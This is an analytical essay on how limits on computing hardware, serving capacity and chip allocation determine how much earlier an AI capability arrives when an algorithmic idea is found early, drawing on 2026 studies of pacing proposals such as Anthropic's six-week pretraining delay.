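In the top row, the idea would have come before the hardware anyway, so finding it six months sooner only lengthens the wait. In the middle row, the realized advance is half the head start. In general, if the hardware arrives before the idea's original date, the realized advance is the head start or the time between those two dates, whichever is shorter. Otherwise, it is zero.

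This rule also translates into amounts of hardware. If hardware triples every year, a developer whose hardware first suffices in month 9 has 32% more than it needs by month 12. To gain the full six months, it must have at least 73% more than it needs by month 12 (3^0.5 ≈ 1.73).

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the rule into a model of AI progress. Better algorithms make a capability possible, but developers can deploy it only when

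computing required ≤ computing available

Burtsev follows two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and superintelligence, which he assumes needs 100 times as much computing. In the scenario he uses, algorithms alone would take 11.8 years to get from one to the other. Headroom is the computing available when the algorithms for AGI are ready, divided by the computing AGI needs. His assumptions imply these delays:

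| Headroom | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | About 4 years |
| 0.75 | About 14 months | About 8 years |

The delays are long because Burtsev assumes, as an illustration, that computing power grows by only 28% a year. If it tripled every year, the 14-month delay would shrink to about three months. But the table still shows that hardware can be ample for one capability and too scarce for the next, so a head start may be worth a lot at one milestone and nothing at a later one.

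A new idea is limited by the hardware its developer can use, not by the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that OpenAI's data-center capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year if it reached 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, after growing about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If computing per watt keeps rising by about 40% a year, OpenAI's total computing would grow roughly 3.5-fold a year. A developer growing this fast gets enough hardware for a new idea sooner than the world's average hardware growth suggests.

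An extreme version of the minimum-hardware case appears in an appendix by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If both are 4, capability is 16. Doubling A to 8 leaves capability at 16, because there isn't enough computing for the better algorithms to help. Doubling T as well raises capability to 64.

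The minimum isn't completely fixed, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have developed methods that need enormous scale because computing was growing so fast. In a long shortage, researchers might look harder for methods that work well in small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

Other discoveries also keep lowering the minimum. If they cut it to a third each year while hardware triples, the gap closes twice as fast, and the developer in the top row of the first table has enough hardware in month 7 instead of month 14. If the idea comes in month 6, the capability then arrives in month 7. If the idea comes in month 12, the capability arrives that same month. The realized advance therefore rises from zero to five months.

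Fixed hardware doesn't limit an earlier idea if enough computing is unused when the idea arrives. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes similar slack before ChatGPT, when manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could turn much of that capacity to AI. Little of that slack was left by 2026. Developers do have some idle chips, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) puts the idle share at 7% in an illustrative breakdown of one company's computing. But this share includes spares, chips that are down for repairs and racks that haven't started work yet, so a researcher with a new idea couldn't use much of it.

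### Ideas that make hardware go further

Many ideas have no minimum. They let a developer get the same result from less hardware. Researchers measure this with effective compute:

effective compute = physical computing × efficiency of the algorithms

An idea that multiplies efficiency by *k* has the same effect as *k* times as much hardware. If hardware grows *g*-fold a year, it takes ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years to grow by that factor without the idea. The realized advance therefore has a limit:

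realized advance ≤ the smaller of the head start and (ln *k* ÷ ln *g*) years

If hardware triples every year, an idea that makes it 1.5 times as productive gives the same gain as 0.37 years of hardware growth (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 = 0.405 ÷ 1.099), or 4.4 months. Even if the idea arrives six months early, no capability can arrive more than 4.4 months early.

To see why, suppose a capability needs a certain amount of effective compute. With the idea, a developer reaches it at most 4.4 months sooner than with hardware growth alone. If the idea had come in month 12 as normal, the developer would have reached it no later than with hardware growth alone. So having the idea earlier brings the capability forward by at most 4.4 months. The gain also can't exceed six months, because before month 6 nobody has the idea in either case.

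| Date reached with hardware alone | Date reached if the idea comes in month 12 | Date reached if the idea comes in month 6 | Realized advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 5 | 0 months |
| Month 8 | Month 8 | Month 6 | 2 months |
| Month 11 | Month 11 | Month 6.6 | 4.4 months |
| Month 14 | Month 12 | Month 9.6 | 2.4 months |
| Month 18 | Month 13.6 | Month 13.6 | 0 months |

The last row applies to everything further in the future. After month 12 the developer has the same hardware and the same idea whether or not the idea came early, so its effective compute is the same too. Any capability that it would have reached only after month 12 arrives exactly when it would have anyway. (If training takes several months, the dates should be read as the start of the training run, since a developer usually can't change the method halfway through.)

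The limit depends heavily on how fast everything else is improving. These are the values of ln *k* ÷ ln *g* in months:

| Gain in efficiency | Growth of 1.5-fold a year | Growth of 3-fold a year | Growth of 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 21 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | 68 | 25 | 13 |

The last column matters because algorithms improve as well as hardware. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithms become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year. If other ideas triple efficiency each year while hardware also triples, effective compute grows ninefold, and an idea that raises efficiency by 50% can bring a capability forward by at most 2.2 months. If other ideas raise efficiency tenfold instead, the limit is 1.4 months. A 50% gain from one idea would also be unusually large, since all other researchers together take 4.4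 months to achieve as much at threefold progress a year.

The first column shows that an efficiency idea saves more months when hardware grows more slowly, because hardware growth then takes longer to provide the same gain. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped the world's stock of hardware from growing, a 50% gain in efficiency would make some capabilities possible that hardware growth could no longer provide. Having that idea six months earlier would then bring those capabilities six months earlier. In normal times, the idea brings capabilities forward only a little, because hardware is growing fast on a schedule that nobody can speed up.

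### Ideas that too few chips can serve

A developer may have enough hardware to create a capability but not enough to offer it to everyone who wants it. The number of users it can serve at once is

users served = min(users who want it, chips for serving ÷ chips per user)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for serving users in month 6, each user needs one chip, and a million people want the new product. The number of chips triples every year. If the idea arrives in month 6, the company can serve 100,000 users that month and about 173,000 by month 12. From then on, it serves the same number of users as it would have if the idea had arrived in month 12, and it reaches a million in month 31 either way.

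The later-of-two-dates rule therefore applies separately to each level of use. The company reaches 100,000 users six months early, 130,000 about three months early, and 200,000 no earlier than it otherwise would have.

Demand for AI was outpacing the supply of chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to process them. OpenAI's use rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and March, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

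Programs could reach Anthropic's Claude models only 98.95% of the time over 90 days, which means about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud companies usually achieve 99.99%, which would have meant 13 minutes. The Decoder describes a software company whose founder preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages.

Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio, wrote in February that the shortage of computing would be "the rate limit on the impact AI will have" (PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*). He also guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day. That rate can't have lasted long, since even 1% a day would make the gap 38 times as large within a year.

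Serving limits matter more than they used to because many recent improvements use more computing for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, programming and science from letting models use more computing while they work on an answer. A developer can show such a capability on a few hard problems long before it can offer it to millions of people.

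When chips are scarce, their price helps decide who gets to use a new capability. In the model by Esposito and Zhang, a company gives a task to AI only if

price of computing × computing needed ÷ AI efficiency + cost of human review ≤ cost of human work

If a person would do a task for $40 and checking the AI's work costs $10, a company can spend up to $30 on computing. At $3 per chip-hour, AI is worth using for any such task that takes up to 10 chip-hours. An idea that makes AI 1.5 times as efficient extends this to tasks that used to take 15 chip-hours. If the new demand raises the price of computing by 30%, the limit falls to tasks that used to take about 11.5 chip-hours. With a fixed number of chips, part of the idea's benefit goes to the chips' owners as higher rent, and some would-be users get no benefit.

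But a capability doesn't always need many users to matter. A mathematician needs a proof only once, and a hacker needs to find a software flaw only once. A developer's own researchers can also use a new model while customers are still waiting for it. In these cases, the serving limit reduces the head start only a little.

### What an efficiency gain is worth on a fixed stock

Higher prices take years to increase the supply of chips much, but an efficiency gain can apply to every installed chip as soon as engineers deploy it. The world had up to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Making all of them 10% more productive would have been equivalent to adding up to 1.6 million, about five weeks of sales at the late-2025 rate. That is also about ten times as many as a 50% price rise would add in a year.

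If an H100-equivalent rents for $3 an hour, this extra computing is worth about $42 billion a year. If scarcity pushes rents up by 30%, the same idea is worth about $55 billion a year. The less hardware supply can respond to demand, the more a developer should be willing to pay for a way to use existing hardware better.

That is consistent with the limit on the realized advance, which is only one month for a 10% gain when hardware triples every year. A stock that triples in a year grows by about 10% in a month, which is an enormous amount of hardware when the stock is this large. The idea can therefore be extremely valuable for that month, even if new hardware would soon have provided the same amount of computing.

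The $42 billion is an upper limit because developers keep many of their best methods secret and engineers often have to adapt the code to each type of chip. Rushing can also damage the product. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic's attempts to free up computing power accidentally worsened its programming tool, Claude Code, at least three times, and that one of these problems took more than a month to fix.

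### Moving chips within a developer's fleet

The minimum-hardware rule assumed that each project gets a fixed share of a developer's chips. In practice, the developer can move chips between experiments, training and serving. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative breakdown, a company uses 64% of its computing for research and development that makes its models more capable, and 19% for serving customers. These figures are not measurements of any real company, but they give a sense of how much computing a developer could move.

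If the company moved a quarter of that research computing to serving, it would have 84% more computing for its customers. With hardware tripling every year, it would otherwise wait almost seven months for that much growth.

Training can gain even more from reallocation, because the final run that produces a new model usually takes only a small part of research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. With the same split, the illustrative company would use 6.4% of its fleet for the final run and 57.6% for experiments.

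In the earlier example, where the hardware suffices only in month 14, the training run's usual share of the company's computing in month 6 is 48% of what it needs. To start at once, the company has to make that share 2.1 times as large, which takes 12% of the computing used for experiments. If the idea had come in month 12, the company could also have started immediately, by moving about 2% of the experiments' computing. Reallocation therefore raises the realized advance from zero to the full six months.

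Moving chips from experiments to a large training run is the most important exception to the cap in the short run, but it has limits. A large training run needs chips that are close together and joined by a fast network, while the chips used for experiments may be scattered over several sites. The company also loses the results of the experiments it cancels, so gaining a capability early may leave it with fewer ideas later. It can't keep moving chips indefinitely either, since a project that already uses half the fleet can at most double its computing.

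OpenAI made this kind of choice in 2026 when it decided to close Sora, its video-generation app, to free up computing power for programming and business products. The total amount of hardware didn't change, but people who made videos with Sora lost the app.

A training delay also shows how much one change in timing matters. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November 2026 that the company was delaying a model's training. The delay was six weeks, but other research and development continued. Lifland (2026) models the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and finds that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

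Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. He also favors a much stronger slowdown, so he has some reason to stress how little this slowdown achieves. But even doubling his estimate gives a delay of less than a week from a six-week change. Starting one training run six weeks early might have a similarly small effect if everything else stayed on schedule.

A lasting change in how a company divides its chips has a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting this capability research to 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. A simple check gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves the researchers with less than a quarter of their computing, and if computing triples each year, they need about 16 months to regain what they lost.

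### Earlier orders and later hardware

An early success can also change the amount of hardware, but only after the lead time. If a new capability persuades companies to order factories in month 6 instead of month 12, and the factories take 30 months to build, they open in month 36 instead of month 42. A head start that seemed to have disappeared by month 12 may therefore return in month 36.

How much of the benefit returns depends on how many of the orders were placed because of the early success. Suppose the factories raise the total amount of hardware by 20%, so that the developer has 20% more than it would have had between months 36 and 42. This has the same effect as an idea with *k* = 1.2. With hardware tripling every year, it brings capabilities forward by at most two months. After month 42, the developer has the same amount of hardware as it would have had otherwise.

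The effect could last longer if each success leads to a larger round of investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before committing to the next stage. If every stage starts six months early, all the later hardware arrives six months early too.

Longer lead times slow this process. If each tenfold stage takes two and a half years to build and investors need another six months to judge it, computing can grow at most 2.2-fold a year on average. If building takes a year longer, the limit falls to 1.8-fold.

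Investors also need to see results. If an idea does nothing until there is enough hardware in month 14, there may be no success to show them before then, and finding the idea early won't bring hardware orders forward. A convincing small-scale test could solve this. An idea that improves efficiency is easier to demonstrate because it works on the hardware a company already has.

Even companies that see strong demand may hold back on buying computing capacity. Amodei has said that it is better to lose customers in the short term than to overestimate demand and go bankrupt, according to Tech Brew. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several leading developers said they were worried they hadn't spent enough on computing, in some cases because demand had grown faster than they expected. An earlier sign of that demand might have led them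 to order more.

Their regret doesn't show that an earlier signal would have had a large effect, because spending was already so high that one success would have to be very impressive to change it much. The biggest cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, including money for capacity that would only arrive later (Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026)).

In a 2023 discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post about training AI on human feedback, one participant guessed that raising total AI investment by 2–5% might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. These guesses predate most of the present expansion, but they fit the small effects that the arithmetic gives when only part of investment responds.

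### When an early capability speeds up research

So far, we have assumed that later ideas arrive on their usual dates. If an early capability helps researchers find the next idea sooner, the realized advance can grow over time and even exceed the original six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that such progress could be especially rapid because software can improve before new factories are built.

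Whether a lead grows or fades depends on what Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = boost to research from a more capable AI ÷ rate at which further progress gets harder

A small lead grows from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. The time needed to develop each generation also limits how fast a lead can grow. With R = 2 and six months per generation, a lead can at most double every six months, however many researchers or chips a developer adds.

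Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the same kind of feedback. They measure capability with an index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more hardware or people if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has averaged about 9% per point since early 2025, which is below that threshold, though they think it is rising. This average is probably too high, because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own claim that AI makes them four times as productive.

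The effect of a change in timing depends heavily on whether it happens once or in every generation. To slow AI down, Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

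Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They use the same forecasting model as Lifland, so the two results don't independently confirm each other. In both, a repeated wait delays superintelligence by more than the length of the wait, while the single six-week delay to training has almost no effect on when it arrives.

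A single idea that arrives six months early is more like the single delay, unless it also makes every later model arrive earlier. It can do that if it makes AI much better at research. But AI systems that do research run on the developer's own chips, so each one the developer adds leaves less computing for experiments, training or customers.

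## Evidence on how much computing limits new ideas

Researchers can test whether an idea needs a lot of hardware by training models of several sizes with and without it. If the idea saves the same share of computing at every size, developers get the full benefit at once. If it saves a much larger share in large runs, developers have to wait for more chips to get part of the benefit.

### Ideas that gain value with scale

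In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on language models to find out which ideas had produced the efficiency gains estimated in an earlier study. That study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its newer parts for older ones, such as the method for keeping track of word order. They measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer parts each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given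 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues next trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The newer parts saved about the same share of computing at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They then extended these trends to 2023 training budgets.

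| Idea | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | Hardly |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms:

share from scale-dependent ideas = ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

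At small scale, all the known ideas together gave less than a 100-fold gain, even with a generous allowance for better data. Over eleven years, that is about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the scale of 2023.

The 88% figure depends on a very long extrapolation, from the roughly 10¹⁷ operations Gundlach and colleagues used to train their largest models to a 2023 budget about 100,000 times larger. Scale-dependent ideas still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers made the measured difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller. But the field has spent far less effort on tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so LSTMs may look worse than they would with equal tuning. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which matters much more now.

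Most of the ideas worked about equally well at any scale, but the transformer, whose benefit depended on scale, alone accounts for 72% of the reconstructed progress. Because it is a single change of design in eleven years, it is not much evidence about the next one.

The transformer was useful on small machines too. Its 7.9-fold gain there was already large, and the larger of the original 2017 models trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Because developers could use it at once and it became more useful every year, it fits neither the case of a strict computing minimum nor that of a fixed efficiency gain. The study estimates that its lead over the LSTM grows by 63% a year as training budgets quadruple annually, even without new ideas.

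Suppose a new idea saves little at first but gains value with scale as fast as the transformer did. If hardware triples every year and the idea makes training 10% more efficient in month 6, it would make training 33% more efficient by month 12. Having the idea in month 6 instead of month 12 would then bring a capability forward by at most 2.3 months. If the gain didn't grow with scale, the maximum would be one month for a 10% gain and 3.1 months for a 33% gain.

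Scale also affects whether anyone notices a good idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that helps only in large runs may look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. A developer could have such an idea six months early and drop it. But this can't be true of most ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations used in two leading models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them on just eight H100 chips.

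### Whether researchers can make up for missing chips

Computing may also limit how soon an idea turns up in the first place, because researchers have to test their guesses. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra research labor can make up for a shortage of computing. They use a standard formula from economics:

research effort = [γ × computing^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labor^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

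Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory with enough good researchers (human or AI) can keep speeding up on the same chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed amount of computing caps research effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, the cap is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the original effort.

| σ | Most that unlimited labor can multiply research effort |
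|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain at all) |
| 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over those years while wages rose. If computing and labor are easy to substitute for each other, the companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee, and they did. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that computing per employee rose about 2.6% for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing.

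But the models also grew, and an experiment on a bigger model takes more computing. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which replaces raw computing with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. In this version, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

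The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and similar sources. The biggest problem is that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments that year implies that it was nine times the amount used for training.

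A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but it probably didn't. The assumption especially weakens the second result because it makes the number of large experiments constant by construction. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation, so most of what remains to explain is changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first result uses better data but leaves out the growth in experiment size, a serious omission if researchers have to test ideas near full scale.

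Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a 2025 post that computing is a weaker bottleneck than such formulas suggest. Better researchers can design more informative experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early, so they learn more from each chip. He also doubted that estimates from ordinary industries, where adding labor means adding workers of the same kind, apply to AI systems that become much smarter. Both points are plausible, but they rely on small experiments predicting the results of large ones, and the transformer's growing advantage is a reason to be cautious about such predictions.

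Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill concluded later that year that resolving the debate would require experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still describe the 2025 estimates as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the people, twice the chips, or both. Theorists have mostly proceeded without this evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models AI replacing human researchers but leaves limits on experimental computing to later work.

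Some newer evidence counts against an extreme bottleneck. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If so, the equal-weight formula rules out values of σ below about 0.43, because they would put the ceiling below the speed already reached. The estimate is rough, since METR wouldn't be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If the total were only 1.3-fold, σ could be as low as 0.23.

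OpenAI's choices also support this. In July 2026 it reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share may have started very small, but the company evidently thought AI labor was worth diverting some chips from other research.

### How fast reasoning models spread

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI created o1 by changing the second stage to train the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024, and other companies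 followed quickly.

| Model | Developer | Release | Time after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | Late November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 14 weeks |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 24 weeks |

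DeepSeek's R1 was the first model to closely match o1 that also had open weights and a published method. It solved 79.8% of the problems from a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released six and a half weeks earlier. Some of these companies must have been working on similar methods before September, because ten weeks is very little time to start from nothing.

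The first versions needed little hardware. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the extra training for R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about twelve days on 512 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. That was 5% of the chip-hours DeepSeek had used to train the underlying model. This count excludes earlier research and failed attempts, which may have used much more. But the world had roughly four to five million H100-equivalents running at the time, so a company could train such a model without waiting for new chips.

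Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computing, though each answer costs far more to produce. If hardware triples every year, a tenfold gain is large enough that having the algorithm six months earlier would bring capabilities forward by the full six months, at least in subjects where long reasoning helps.

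Even so, the method depended on earlier hardware, because it works much better on a strong pretrained model. DeepSeek's large model scored 71% on the mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone. A model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many, scored 47% after similar training. If the method had been found in early 2024 instead of September, it would probably have worked almost as well, since strong pretrained models already existed. If it had been found in 2019, it might have been interesting but of little practical use.

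Serving capacity limited use more than training did. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it limited paying ChatGPT users to 30 messages a week, though it raised the limit within days. It also gave access to programmers only if they had already spent at least $1,000 with the company. These limits don't prove a chip shortage, since a company may also cap a preview to watch for problems. There is clearer evidence of a shortage at DeepSeek, which stopped accepting new payments from programmers for nearly three weeks in February 2025, citing a lack of server capacity.

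That shortage was specific to DeepSeek. Because anyone could download R1, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their own machines within two weeks of its release. The limits slowed heavy use for some weeks or months, but researchers could easily try a reasoning model in early 2025. Later reasoning models used much more hardware. OpenAI said that o3, released in April 2025, took about ten times as much training computing as o1.

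### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

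Lifland and the AI Futures Project expect Anthropic's six-week delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length. The main reason is that the delay covers only pretraining, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. Researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime, and the January run can use what they find.

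A run that starts late can make up part of the delay. Suppose a run that would have taken 90 days starts six weeks late, and the company's effective compute grows ninefold a year. By then, better algorithms and additional chips let the company do 29% more each day. If it puts all of that improvement into this run, the run takes 70 days and finishes 22 days late instead of 42.

That still leaves three weeks, so most of the difference must come from something else. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. In that case, progress toward dangerous capabilities would continue through reinforcement learning while the pretraining run was postponed.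 If reinforcement learning soon stopped producing gains without better pretraining, the true delay could be much longer than a few days. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvements in pretraining matter.

Anthropic can use the chips meant for the run for experiments, reinforcement learning on existing models, safety research or customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, if a tenth of research computing goes to final training runs, postponing one frees enough chips to give experiments 11% more computing. Over six weeks, that is nearly five extra days' worth of experiments. How much those experiments speed up research depends on σ, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, and extra chips are less useful when many of the people who would run the experiments have moved to other work. Chips that go to customers or safety research may be very useful there, but they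 don't make up for any of the delay.

Lifland also modeled a shorter wait, in which Anthropic would hold off for 14 days before using each new model for AI research, even as progress accelerated. This would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining such waits with a cap on research computing, because a cap slows research immediately while the benefits of waiting build up over time.

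The estimate of two to three days comes from a forecasting model, and nobody has observed what would have happened without the delay. It also concerns dangerous capabilities in general, so Anthropic's next model may well reach customers several weeks late. A late training run is also not quite the reverse of an early idea, because the run can use what researchers learn during the delay, while an early idea has to be tried with older methods and fewer chips.

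A six-week delay can also affect a company's rank more than the date when a capability first appears. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lead of that length may matter less between countries. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing, not being a few months ahead in research.
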